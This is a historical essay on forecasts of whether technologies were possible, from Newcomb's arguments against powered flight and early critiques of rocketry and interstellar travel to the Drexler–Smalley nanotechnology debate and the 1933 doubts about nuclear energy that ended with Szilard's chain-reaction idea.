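The power needed to fly is drag times speed, and drag is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, which stays about the same if the shape does. So the power needed for each pound of machine rises by 41 per cent, like the speed, and the total power rises to 8 × 1.41, or 11.3, times what it was. With an engine that could deliver that much power, Newcomb's larger machine would carry eight buttons.

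The square-cube law therefore means that a larger flying machine needs more power per pound, but it doesn't by itself make flight impossible. Weight rises as the cube of length, so the power needed per pound rises slowly, as the sixth root of weight. Going from Le Conte's 50-pound bird to a 750-pound machine of the same shape multiplies the weight by 15 but the power needed per pound by just 1.57. Birds reach a size limit because muscle doesn't deliver more power per pound in a larger animal, whereas engines had become several times lighter in a few years.

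Newcomb had a partial reply. He pointed out that doubling the size of a steam engine would give more than four but less than eight times the power. A flying machine needs 11.3 times the power when its size doubles, so each doubling would leave it short by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.8. This would be a serious obstacle if engineers had to build large machines as exact enlargements of small ones.

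Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had already pointed out that a large machine can in effect be many small ones joined together. Newcomb conceded that this was "quite true" and said that his law applied only to machines built on the same model. He then asked how anyone could combine the forces of ten thousand watch-sized flyers. But engineers were already combining small units in more practical ways, and the Wrights used two of them. An engine with four cylinders gives about four times the power of one cylinder for about four times the weight, and a biplane adds wing area by putting one wing above another.

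Newcomb also thought a large, thin wing would be too weak. He wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. The Wrights stretched cloth over a frame and braced it with a truss that Chanute had adapted from bridges. The Flyer's wings carried 1.47 pounds per square foot, according to the specifications in *1903 Wright Flyer*, while a duck's carry about 2.3. A three-pound duck scaled up to the Flyer's weight, with its proportions unchanged, would have a load of about 14.

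Newcomb's 1903 article explains that a slightly tilted plane can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. This undoes his scaling argument, which leaves out the effect of speed.

### The power the Wright Flyer needed

The same reasoning gives an estimate for the real machine:

power = weight × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio ÷ propeller efficiency.

*Reflections on the Wright Experience*, engineer Kochersberger's account of building and flying a reproduction of the Flyer, gives a flying weight of 750 pounds. Orville's telegram home, quoted in *The Achievement of Flight*, reports an average speed through the air of 31 miles per hour, or 45.5 feet per second. Multiplying weight by speed gives about 34,100 foot-pounds per second, or 62 horsepower. According to Kochersberger, the brothers' 1902 glider had a lift-to-drag ratio of 7. If the Flyer matched it, its propellers had to deliver a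 seventh of the 62 horsepower, or 8.9. *Wright Engines & Props* puts the propellers' efficiency at 66 per cent, so the engine had to supply about 13.4 horsepower. Later tests on reproductions suggest that the propellers may have reached 82 per cent, which would reduce the power needed from the engine to 10.8 horsepower.

The engine gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and had dropped to 12 by the end of a minute. The longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. The Flyer therefore had barely enough power. (The estimate ignores losses in the chain drive, which slightly raised the power needed, and the extra lift from flying close to the ground, which lowered it.) With propellers that were 66 per cent efficient and the lift-to-drag ratio of 5 that Kochersberger gives for the brothers' earlier glider, it would have needed nearly 19 horsepower and probably could not have taken off with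 that engine.

Chanute had published a similar calculation nine years earlier. He estimated that a fixed-wing machine could carry 100 pounds per horsepower and that the motor could make up half the weight, so a motor weighing up to 50 pounds per horsepower would be light enough. Both estimates were too high. The Flyer carried 62.5 pounds per horsepower, and its engine made up only 24 per cent of the weight, which lowers the limit to 15 pounds. But the steam engines of Hargrave and Maxim weighed even less than that per horsepower, at least before allowing for water and fuel.

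Chanute also accepted the square-cube law, and took it as a reason to build the first machine as small as possible, just big enough for one man. Newcomb, who saw the law as a reason to think that nobody would succeed, did not give a figure for the weight of an engine in either article.

### Stopping and landing

Newcomb raised two further objections, which he treated as preliminary. He asked how a pilot could stop, since only speed holds an aeroplane up. A pilot who slows down begins to fall, and once he stops "he falls a dead mass". Newcomb also argued that any engine failure in the air would be fatal, whereas a broken-down steamship floats until help comes.

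Newcomb imagined the machine flying at several hundred feet per second, but the Wright Flyer flew at about 45. At 300 feet per second, it would have had 44 times as much energy to lose on landing. Tilting the wings more steeply increases the resistance, which slows the machine, and keeps up the lift at the lower speed. Newcomb considered this method but objected to the extra resistance.

An aeroplane can still glide if its engine fails. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 7, an aeroplane whose engine stops at 100 feet can glide about 700 feet before it touches the ground. By 1896, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already made many successful glides, landing each time without power.

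Newcomb had a point about landing places. In 1894 Chanute listed "alighting safely anywhere" among the unsolved problems and complained that most designers had glossed over it. Aeroplanes still can't land anywhere they like, so people built airfields for them.

### What birds proved

Birds were an existence proof for flying machines because they already did what the machines were meant to do. They proved that the laws of nature allow a body heavier than air to fly, and to stop and land without wrecking itself. Newcomb called the bird's landing the "only ray of hope" on the question of landing safely.

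Birds also provided a check on calculations about flight. Chanute recalled that a few years earlier nobody could use the accepted formulas to explain how birds stayed up. If a formula rules out something that we can observe, either the formula is wrong or the calculation leaves something out. Here the formulas understated lift. *Artificial and Natural Flight* (Maxim, 1908) reports Chanute's judgement that an aeroplane lifted twenty times as much in practice as Newton's formula predicted.

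Newcomb was right that birds did not prove a machine could carry a person. He wrote that a man weighs more than any bird that flies, and that the machine would have to carry him as dead weight in addition to its own weight. The Wrights were less careful. Orville recalled that when they read a book about birds in 1899, they couldn't see anything in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale. That skips the step Newcomb was disputing, because enlargement changes the requirements, as the 41 per cent shows, and somebody had to check that engines could meet them.

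Still, the brothers were thinking mainly of gliding and soaring birds, and the inference is much safer for those. A bird gliding on still wings stays up without muscular effort, so the limits of muscle don't apply to it. It shows that the wing works, and a forecaster can look for a suitable engine separately.

### What a careful sceptic knew by December 1903

In 1799, George Cayley in England sketched an aeroplane with a fixed wing and a tail, as Culick (2003) describes in *The Wright Brothers*. Cayley's principle was that one part of the machine should provide lift and another thrust. This gave inventors a design to try, but a drawing was weak evidence that it would work.

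Lilienthal's glides should have counted for much more, since they showed that a wing light enough for one man to carry could hold him up. The other evidence for powered flight came from Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, who flew an unmanned steam-driven model with a 14-foot span on 6 May 1896. It made repeated flights of about 3,000 feet over the Potomac and came down gently on the water, which showed that an engine could lift itself, its boiler and its fuel. Newcomb predicted in 1901, five years after these flights, that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

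The scaling rule implies that enlarging Langley's model to the Flyer's 40-foot span would take about 1.7 times as much power per pound. Chanute's figures show that the best steam engines became more than five times lighter for their power between 1890 and 1894. A careful sceptic who put these facts together in 1896 should have stopped claiming that a crewed machine was impossible, though he could still have thought it was a long way off.

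The best reason to doubt powered flight was the difficulty of control, though neither Le Conte nor Newcomb made it his main argument. Chanute judged balance the most important problem still unsolved, and Lilienthal died in 1896 after he failed to steady his glider by shifting his weight. But birds keep their balance in flight, and nothing suggested that a law of nature prevented a machine from doing the same.

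The Wrights' experiments were mostly evidence about when powered flight would arrive. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had predicted, which might have seemed to support the sceptics. The brothers built a wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes, and traced the error. Culick attributes it to the wrong value that was then generally accepted for a constant in the lift formula. Their 1902 glider, built from the new data, could be steered and made 250 flights in five days. Anyone who knew this should have expected powered flight within a few years. Newcomb may well not have known, since much of the detail was in private letters to Chanute.

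He did know about Langley's full-sized machine, which was meant to carry a pilot. It fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903, fifteen days before his article appeared, and again on 8 December. Suppose a first attempt of this kind has a 1 in 10 chance of success if crewed flight is possible. Failure then has a probability of 0.9 if flight is possible and 1 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.11 in favour of impossibility. Two independent failures would give a ratio of 1.23, enough to raise someone's belief that flight is impossible from 50 per cent to 55. The increase should be smaller than that, because both failures involved the same machine and launching method. The machine went into the water almost as soon as it left the launcher, so the trials gave very little evidence about whether its wings and engine could have kept it in the air.

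Newcomb went further and thought it fair to deduce that the difficulties were insurmountable, partly because every attempt had failed and partly because Maxim had not followed up a machine that rose from its track. But an inventor can stop for many reasons, and lack of money is a common one. The Wrights flew nine days after Langley's second crash.

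## How calculations against spaceflight went wrong

Newcomb argued against the aeroplane without working out how much power one would need. Several critics of spaceflight did calculate how much fuel a rocket would need, and their arithmetic was mostly right. Their calculations make their arguments easier to check than a flat dismissal such as the astronomer Richard Woolley's. They usually went wrong in their assumptions about the rocket or its route.

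### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Suppose that a rocket of mass m, drifting in empty space, throws out a small mass Δm at speed u relative to itself. The total momentum stays the same, so the rocket gains a speed Δv such that

m × Δv = u × Δm.

Throwing out 1 per cent of its present mass therefore adds 1 per cent of the exhaust speed, whether the rocket is full or nearly empty. Adding up such steps until the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

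m₀/m₁ = e^(v/u).

Here m₀ is the mass at the start, m₁ the mass left at the end, v the total speed gained, and e about 2.718. Engineers call m₀/m₁ the mass ratio. To reach its own exhaust speed, a rocket needs a mass ratio of 2.7. For twice the exhaust speed it needs 7.4, for five times 148, and for ten times about 22,000. The ratio rises so steeply because the fuel burned early also has to accelerate the fuel burned later.

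Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation in Russia in 1903, but few people abroad knew his work. Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth, a Transylvanian who wrote in German, reached the same results independently. In *Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, Goddard (1919) calculated that an efficient rocket would need a starting mass of between 3.6 and 89.6 pounds for each pound it raised, depending on the height and other assumptions. For a ship's signal rocket, which had a slow exhaust and a heavy case, he found that the starting masses would be roughly those numbers raised to the 27th power, so 3.6 pounds would become about a million billion. A critic thinking only of signal rockets could have called the project hopeless in good faith. Goddard concluded that an efficient rocket, made up mostly of propellant, could send a small mass away from the Earth altogether.

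Nothing in the derivation involves air. The New York Times editorial *A Severe Strain on Credulity* (1920) missed this. It accepted that Goddard's rocket could climb through the atmosphere, and that it might reach the Moon if it gained enough speed before leaving the air. But it argued that the rocket's explosions would have no effect in a vacuum, where they would have nothing to push against. This was a plain error in physics, because a rocket pushes against its own exhaust. Goddard fired a revolver in a vacuum and showed that it still recoiled, as Carter recounts in *Rockets to the Moon*. In a 1921 Scientific American article, Goddard reported that the reaction was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than at full pressure. According to Benningfield, the newspaper published its regrets on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 launched.

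### Bickerton and the energy of nitroglycerine

In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton, a populariser of science, published an argument against sending a projectile into space, which Clarke (1962) reprints in *Hazards of Prophecy*. A projectile needs a speed of 7 miles (11.3 km) per second to escape the Earth's gravity, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, which Bickerton called "our most violent explosive", holds less than 1,500 calories per gram. He reasoned that even with nothing to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, so the proposal "appears to be basically impossible".

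Both figures are sound, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket can burn it near the Earth and leave the spent gas behind, as long as enough of the energy ends up in the payload.

Bickerton's own numbers show how much fuel that would take. Because energy grows as the square of speed, if all 1,500 calories went into the motion of the exhaust, the payload would have to reach √(15,180/1,500), or 3.18, times the exhaust speed. The rocket equation then gives a mass ratio of e^3.18, or about 24, so in the ideal case 23 kg of nitroglycerine could send 1 kg away from the Earth. The payload would end up with 44 per cent of the energy and the exhaust with the rest.

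Clarke also criticises Bickerton for choosing nitroglycerine, since kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives much more energy for its weight. Goddard had made the same point about liquid fuels. But a better fuel would still have failed Bickerton's test. Even hydrogen and oxygen, one of the best chemical combinations, release only about 3,200 calories per gram, so the test would rule out every rocket that has since left the Earth.

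Bickerton wrote of "shooting" a "projectile", so he may have had a gun in mind. A gun has a real difficulty, because the gas has to keep up with the shell along the whole barrel. His energy argument leaves this out, and it fails for a gun too, because the powder doesn't have to leave Earth with the shell.

People kept repeating the argument after his death as accepted fact. A New Zealand newspaper column, *Random Notes*, repeated the figure of 15,000 calories in 1935. Carter relates that in 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion had frightened listeners, the news agency Science Service reassured the public that no rocket could carry enough fuel to leave even Mars. But escaping Mars takes a speed of about 5 km per second, which a rocket with an exhaust speed of 2.5 km per second can reach with a mass ratio of only 7.4.

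A real rocket needs more than the ideal mass ratio because it must also lift its tanks and engines. Perring, a deputy director of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, reported that the V-2, the missile Germany fired at London in 1944 and 1945, weighed 12.5 tons at launch. More than two-thirds of that was fuel and nearly a ton was warhead. Burning two-thirds of its weight gives a rocket 1.1 times its exhaust speed, far short of 3.18.

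The remedy is to stack rockets and drop each one when it is empty, a method Goddard patented in 1914. Three stages, each no better built than a V-2, would together gain 3.3 times the exhaust speed. Each stage carries the next as its payload, so the whole stack would weigh 12.5 × 12.5 × 12.5, or about 2,000, times as much as the final payload. That ratio is far above 24, even if the engines could use all of nitroglycerine's energy, but the difficulty is one of expense.

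### Campbell's million tons

The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell used a much more careful method. In a 1941 paper, he calculated that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke, writing in 1962, put the correct figure for the rockets of his day at very roughly one ton per pound. He found no fault in Campbell's mathematics but blamed two of his assumptions, that the rocket would follow a path that wasted energy and that it would accelerate so slowly that it burned most of its fuel working against gravity near the Earth.

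The rocket equation shows how two such assumptions could produce a millionfold error. At 2,240 pounds to the ton, Campbell's figure is a mass ratio of 2.2 billion and Clarke's is 2,240. The natural logarithm of the mass ratio is v/u, the speed the rocket must produce divided by its exhaust speed. It is 21.5 for Campbell and 7.7 for Clarke. Campbell therefore overstated v/u by a factor of only about 2.8, though the comparison is rough because Clarke's figure includes the weight of tanks and engines.

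Low acceleration wastes fuel because thrust that supports the rocket's weight adds no speed. If the thrust is three times the weight, a third of it holds the rocket up, and gaining 1 km per second takes as much fuel as gaining 1.5 km per second would in empty space. If the thrust is one and a half times the weight, the same gain takes as much fuel as gaining 3 km per second would in empty space.

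The path matters just as much. An economical trip to the Moon and back requires a total velocity change of about 16 km per second, with 11 to leave the Earth, 2.5 to land on the Moon and 2.5 to leave it. On its return, the ship can slow down in the Earth's atmosphere using almost no fuel. A ship that brakes with its engine instead needs another 11 km per second.

The table adds these mistakes one at a time, assuming an exhaust speed of 2.5 km per second. The numbers illustrate how the mistakes change the result and are not Campbell's own.

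| Assumptions | Speed the engine must supply (km/s) | Ideal take-off weight per pound returned |
|---|---|---|
| Economical path, braking in the air | 16 | 0.27 tons |
| Braking with the engine | 27 | 22 tons |
| Braking with the engine, and low acceleration doubles every cost | 54 | 1.1 million tons |

An exhaust speed of 2.5 km per second was a reasonable assumption at the time. Soon after the war, Time's *Interplanetary Travel* reported an estimate that a 100-ton spaceship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen to reach space, which implies about the same exhaust speed.

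Better assumptions were already in print. In the 1920s Walter Hohmann, the city architect of Essen, had calculated economical paths between the planets. The newspaper report *Just Moonshine* described a 1938 British plan for a 5,000-ton Moon ship with a 20-ton cabin, costing £20 million. That is 250 tons of ship for each ton of cabin. By Clarke's later figure, this ratio was about nine times too low, while Campbell's was a million times too high. A forecaster who got such different answers from the same equation should have compared the assumptions before believing either.

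### Cherwell and Bush on long-range missiles

In May 1945, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel and could carry only a negligible payload. His statement often appears in lists of blunders, but it contained no mistake in physics. Clarke accepts the arithmetic and objects only to the conclusion Cherwell let his listeners draw, that such a weapon was impracticable.

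In the debate recorded in Hansard (1945), Cherwell judged a missile's usefulness by its destructiveness, accuracy and cheapness. A huge rocket that delivers a small charge of ordinary explosive somewhere near a city fails that test. An atomic bomb does thousands of times more damage. Clarke estimates that a rocket carrying the five-ton bomb of 1945 between continents would have weighed about 200 tons. The bomb would have been only 2.5 per cent of that weight, but enough to destroy a city. Lord Brabazon had raised the possibility of atomic explosives in the same debate, and warned that rockets could devastate American industry within twenty years.

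Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a precise 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years" and that nobody in the world knew how to build one. This was a forecast about timing, and "many years" was a reasonable guess, because the Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile nearly twelve years later, in August 1957. Clarke calls the American decision to neglect such rockets the greatest failure of nerve in history, but he also notes that later bombs were five times lighter and several hundred times more powerful, so there was some case for waiting.

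Bush's serious mistake was his advice that "we can leave that out of our thinking". He gave the weapon a low chance of arriving within a few years, F(T), but his advice made sense only if the chance that it was possible at all, p, was close to zero. Others were already thinking about such a weapon. *Where We Stand*, a 1945 report to the US Army Air Forces that Gorn and von Kármán reprint, included a figure titled "6000-Mile Rocket".

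### Purcell's trip to a star and back

In *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space* (1960), the physicist Edward Purcell made a calculation against spaceflight that still holds. He considered a round trip to a place 12 light years away, in a ship that reaches 99 per cent of the speed of light on each leg and stops at each end. The trip takes 28 years by clocks on Earth, but the travellers age only ten years because time passes more slowly for them at such speeds.

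Near the speed of light, c, the rocket equation becomes

m₀/m₁ = [(c + v)/(c − v)]^(c/2u).

Purcell first assumed a perfect fusion engine, which turns hydrogen into helium and puts all the released energy into the exhaust. Its exhaust speed is about one-eighth of c. Reaching 99 per cent of c then requires a mass ratio of 1.6 billion, not counting the fuel needed to slow down.

He then switched to matter and antimatter, which annihilate each other and turn entirely into radiation, which leaves at c. The mass ratio for one change of speed drops to √199, or about 14. The ship has to speed up, stop, speed up again and stop again, so the total ratio is 14 to the fourth power, or about 40,000. A ten-ton payload needs a 400,000-ton rocket, half of it antimatter. At the start, the engine must emit about 10¹⁸ watts of gamma rays, several times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

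Purcell's argument succeeds where Bickerton's failed because it is a bounding calculation, which gives the best possible performance of any rocket that carries all its fuel. No such rocket can have an exhaust faster than light, so better engineering can only bring a real ship's mass ratio down toward 40,000. The need to manufacture antimatter adds to the difficulty. Rider (1997), in *Fundamental Constraints on Large-Scale Antimatter Rocket Propulsion*, found broad limits on every production method he examined.

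But Purcell's stated conclusion went well beyond that mission. He dismissed everyone who had seriously talked of settling space beyond the solar system, and said such ideas belonged "on the cereal box". He made clear, though, that he wasn't discussing trips to the Moon or Mars. The student reporter Gerald Davidson left most of the conditions out of his headline, *Voyages to Other Solar Systems Are Not Feasible, Says Purcell*, and misreported a billionfold mass ratio as a billion times the mass of the Earth.

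Phoenix (2015), in *The Cereal Box*, accepts Purcell's calculation but questions three of its assumptions: the speed, the return trip, and the need to carry all the fuel from the start. Purcell's formula shows how much the speed and the return trip matter.

| Journey of 12 light years | Mass ratio, perfect fusion | Mass ratio, perfect antimatter |
|---|---|---|
| There and back at 99% of c, stopping at each end | 6 × 10³⁶ | 40,000 |
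| One way at 99% of c, then stopping | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 199 |
| One way at 10% of c, then stopping | 5 | 1.2 |

The slow journey takes about 120 years, so it needs either a robot or a crew willing to have their descendants finish the trip. A fusion engine of that quality may never exist, but a mass ratio of 5 is no reason to call the trip impossible. If time doesn't matter, existing rockets are fast enough. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Reach* (2022) puts the journey to the nearest star at well over 70,000 years at Voyager 1's speed.

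The rocket equation doesn't limit a spacecraft that carries no propellant. For example, a laser in the solar system could push a craft with a thin sail and no engine. Centauri Dreams' *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* reports that Coryn Bailer-Jones, who wrote a textbook on the subject, considers fusion and beam-driven sails the most likely routes. A beam-driven craft is harder to stop at its destination, so a flyby probe is the easiest mission to defend.

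### Exploratory engineering

Tsiolkovsky had taken the opposite approach to the critics, asking what known physics would allow someone to build. The engineer K. Eric Drexler named this method exploratory engineering and took Tsiolkovsky's rockets as his model. Drexler describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias.

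The method uses only established physics and assumes components worse than engineers could probably make. It leaves wide margins for whatever the calculation omits. The result is a claim that some machine could work, with no date and no suggestion that the design is the best one.

The V-2's exhaust left at about 2 km per second, so a stage of the same quality would add about 2.2 km per second to a rocket's speed. Six stages would add about 13 km per second, which is 2 more than escape speed and leaves a margin for gravity and air resistance. Each stage must weigh 12.5 times as much as its load, counting the load itself, so the whole rocket must weigh 12.5⁶, or nearly 4 million, times its payload. Sending 1 kg away from the Earth would therefore take a rocket of roughly 3,800 tons. Nobody would want to pay for such a rocket, but someone who did this calculation in 1945 could have been fairly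 sure that escape from the Earth was possible, because every improvement in fuel or tanks would make it easier. The margin would still have to cover problems such as steering and separating the stages.

Showing that a machine is possible is easier than showing that it is impossible, because one adequate design, however clumsy, is enough to prove that it can exist, while an impossibility argument has to cover every design. For the same reason, crude assumptions can be safe in an argument for possibility but not in one against it. Campbell's argument that the Moon was out of reach failed because it assumed a wasteful path, which would have been acceptable in an argument that the Moon was within reach.

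### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

Drexler applied the method to machines that build things molecule by molecule. *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", tiny devices that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) made a narrower and more detailed case for factories in which arrays of stiff molecular devices guide reactive molecules into place. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that Drexler considers the earlier analysis more uncertain. A critic can refute the proposal for assemblers without refuting the one for factories.

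Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, a machine must control all the atoms around the place where the bond forms. It would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit in the space because they are made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

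Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would bring one reactive molecule up to another in the right position, and the two would react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed to the ribosome, the molecular machine in living cells that builds proteins from genetic instructions. In their published 2003 exchange, Smalley answered that biological machines work in water, which restricts what they can make, and asked what chemistry would work without it. Drexler said that *Nanosystems* relied on neither water nor enzymes.

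Smalley's objection had the same weakness as Kaku's old argument against invisibility, because it assumed something about the design that his opponent did not. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can follow instructions and build complicated molecules, but not that stiff, dry machines can build diamond, just as birds didn't prove that an engine could lift a man.

Heat is a good test of Drexler's margins because it makes every small part jiggle. The typical displacement of a springy arm is √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and s the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. That is small compared with the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, so the arm can target a single atom. An arm a hundred times softer wobbles by 0.2 nanometres and would often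 hit the wrong atom. The simplest version of the objection from heat therefore fails if the arm is stiff enough.

The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, argues that supporters underestimate the combined effect of thermal jiggling and the strong forces between surfaces at that scale, especially outside a cold, near-perfect vacuum. He also sees a huge gap between present technology and the proposed machines. Drexler would start with soft, biological-style components, but Jones finds it unclear how anyone would get from those to hard ones.

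The missing route is mainly an objection about time, and exploratory engineering isn't meant to predict when something will be built. The surface forces are a more serious objection. A margin protects a design against errors in quantities the designer has thought of, such as an arm's wobble, but not against a part that sticks or rearranges itself in a way the calculation leaves out. Rocket designers had tested real engines. Goddard, for example, measured the thrust of his liquid-fuelled engines on a test stand and used the results to estimate an exhaust speed of over 5,000 feet per second. The corresponding evidence for Drexler's factories would be a stiff molecular device that repeatedly puts reactive molecules in the right place and releases them.

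## Judging a technology whose mechanism is unknown, as nuclear energy was in 1933

In 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold an enormous store of energy, but every method they had of deliberately releasing it used more energy than it released. Nuclear energy had a missing mechanism, meaning a physical process that a technology needs but nobody has yet found. Forecasters have less to work with in such a case than they do with a rocket, because there is no design to check. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called hopes of atomic power "moonshine" in September 1933, a little over nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran.

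### The energy store

The first evidence came from radioactivity. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. The chemist Frederick Soddy later estimated the energy from radioactive elements at nearly a million times what anyone had obtained from the same weight of other matter, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens report in *Nuclear Fission* (1986).

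By the 1920s physicists could also calculate the energy stored in atoms from atomic weights, using Einstein's equation E = mc². The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1920 that four hydrogen atoms, at 1.008 each, weigh 4.032, while a helium atom weighs 4. Turning hydrogen into helium would therefore convert about 0.8 per cent of the mass into energy. A kilogram of hydrogen would lose about 8 grams, equivalent to the heat from burning about 24,000 tons of coal. Eddington thought this process probably kept the stars hot.

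Radium showed that nuclei can release energy without anyone supplying it, and the Sun was probably another example, so no law of nature forbade a net energy gain. But nobody could speed up radium's decay or reproduce the inside of a star.

The other method was bombardment. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, whereas a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule. But by Rutherford's later figure, only one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If accelerating each proton took a million electronvolts, each split would have required 100 trillion electronvolts. To break even, one proton in every 17 would have had to split a nucleus.

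Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, told reporters that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". It was harder than aiming, because protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, and a proton passing through a solid usually loses its energy to electrons before it gets near a nucleus.

### What Rutherford meant by "moonshine"

Reports differ on what Rutherford said about atomic energy at a meeting of the British Association on 11 September 1933. In the Times version, which *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, he called proton bombardment a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Badash and colleagues quote a version in which he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. According to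 another report, he added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported only that experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine.

With the limitation, the remark was true because it covered only the methods of 1933. "Not likely ever" was a much stronger claim, and an experiment with protons couldn't support it.

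The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible new weapon. There is some evidence for this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence. But in 1919 he told a friend privately that he wasn't worried and slept soundly. And in a public lecture in 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. He would hardly have drawn the audience's attention to the neutron if he had been trying to hide the danger.

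Badash and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that wild newspaper stories about boundless energy irritated Rutherford. In a Web of Stories recording, the physicist Edward Teller remembered Rutherford spending most of a talk on how hard it is to bring nuclei close together. That objection is sound for protons but doesn't apply to neutrons, which have no charge.

### Einstein's and Millikan's doubts

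Albert Einstein gave much the same reason when reporters in Pittsburgh asked him about atomic energy in December 1934. According to *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence* (Topper and Vincent, 2007), he felt "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure" that nobody would convert matter into energy for practical purposes. He compared the attempt to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. The comparison fits protons from an accelerator, each of which takes energy to fire, but not a reaction that supplies its own projectiles.

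In *Available Energy*, Millikan (1928), the head of the California Institute of Technology, tried to rule out every nuclear source of energy. He used the British physicist Francis Aston's precise measurements of atomic masses to work out which nuclear changes could release energy. He found that only heavy elements could do so by ejecting a helium nucleus, and that lighter ones make up more than 99 per cent of all matter. He thought the heavy elements could perhaps supply a little energy, but no more. Building heavier elements out of hydrogen would release practically unlimited energy, but he believed that cosmic rays came from this process, and he inferred from them that it happened only in interstellar space. He saw "not even a remote likelihood" that people could ever use it.

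Millikan drew the wrong conclusions from Aston's good mass measurements. A rare element can still hold a great deal of energy. A ton of ordinary rock contains about 3 grams of uranium, and splitting all of it would release as much energy as burning some 8 tons of coal. Millikan also considered only one way for a heavy nucleus to break up, although the same masses implied that splitting one into two medium-sized nuclei would release far more energy. Cosmic rays are mostly fast charged particles, but his case against using hydrogen depended on the mistaken theory that newly formed atoms emit them.

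Physicists grew more pessimistic as they learned more. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said in 1936 that each advance in knowledge of nuclear reactions made the goal seem more remote. Shortly before the discovery of fission, H. C. Dickinson of the US National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically". He was wrong that it was unattainable, but he did separate the question of practicality from that of physical possibility.

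### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, read about Rutherford's speech and kept thinking about it. He later recalled that the answer came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. Some writers date this to 12 September 1933, the day of the Times report, but the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October.

Szilard started from the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered at Cambridge the year before. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it and it doesn't lose its energy to electrons. In a large enough block of material, nearly every neutron will eventually be absorbed by a nucleus, so few are wasted. But making free neutrons with an accelerator takes far more energy than their absorption could release.

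So the reaction would have to make its own neutrons. If an element released energy and two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. Ten doublings give about a thousand reactions, and 20 give about a million. A kilogram of uranium (which was not yet Szilard's candidate) contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ atoms. Since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, about 81 doublings are enough to reach every atom. With fast neutrons, each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 81 take less than a millionth of a second.

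Real chains lose some neutrons, through the surface or to nuclei that absorb them without splitting. Whether a chain keeps growing depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each reaction that cause another one. If k is 0.99, a single neutron leads to about 100 reactions in all before the chain dies out. If k is 1.01, the chain keeps growing, though it takes about 5,600 steps to reach as many atoms as 81 doublings would.

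The size of a lump of uranium matters because neutrons appear throughout the material but escape only through its surface. The square-cube law, which Newcomb held against large aeroplanes, favours large lumps of uranium because they have less surface for their volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction is called the critical mass.

Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He still had no suitable element. He suspected beryllium, because the published atomic masses suggested that its nucleus could release energy, but the published mass of helium was wrong. Knocking a neutron out of beryllium takes about 1.7 million electronvolts. Parts of the patent also relied on clumps of two or four neutrons, which nobody had shown to exist.

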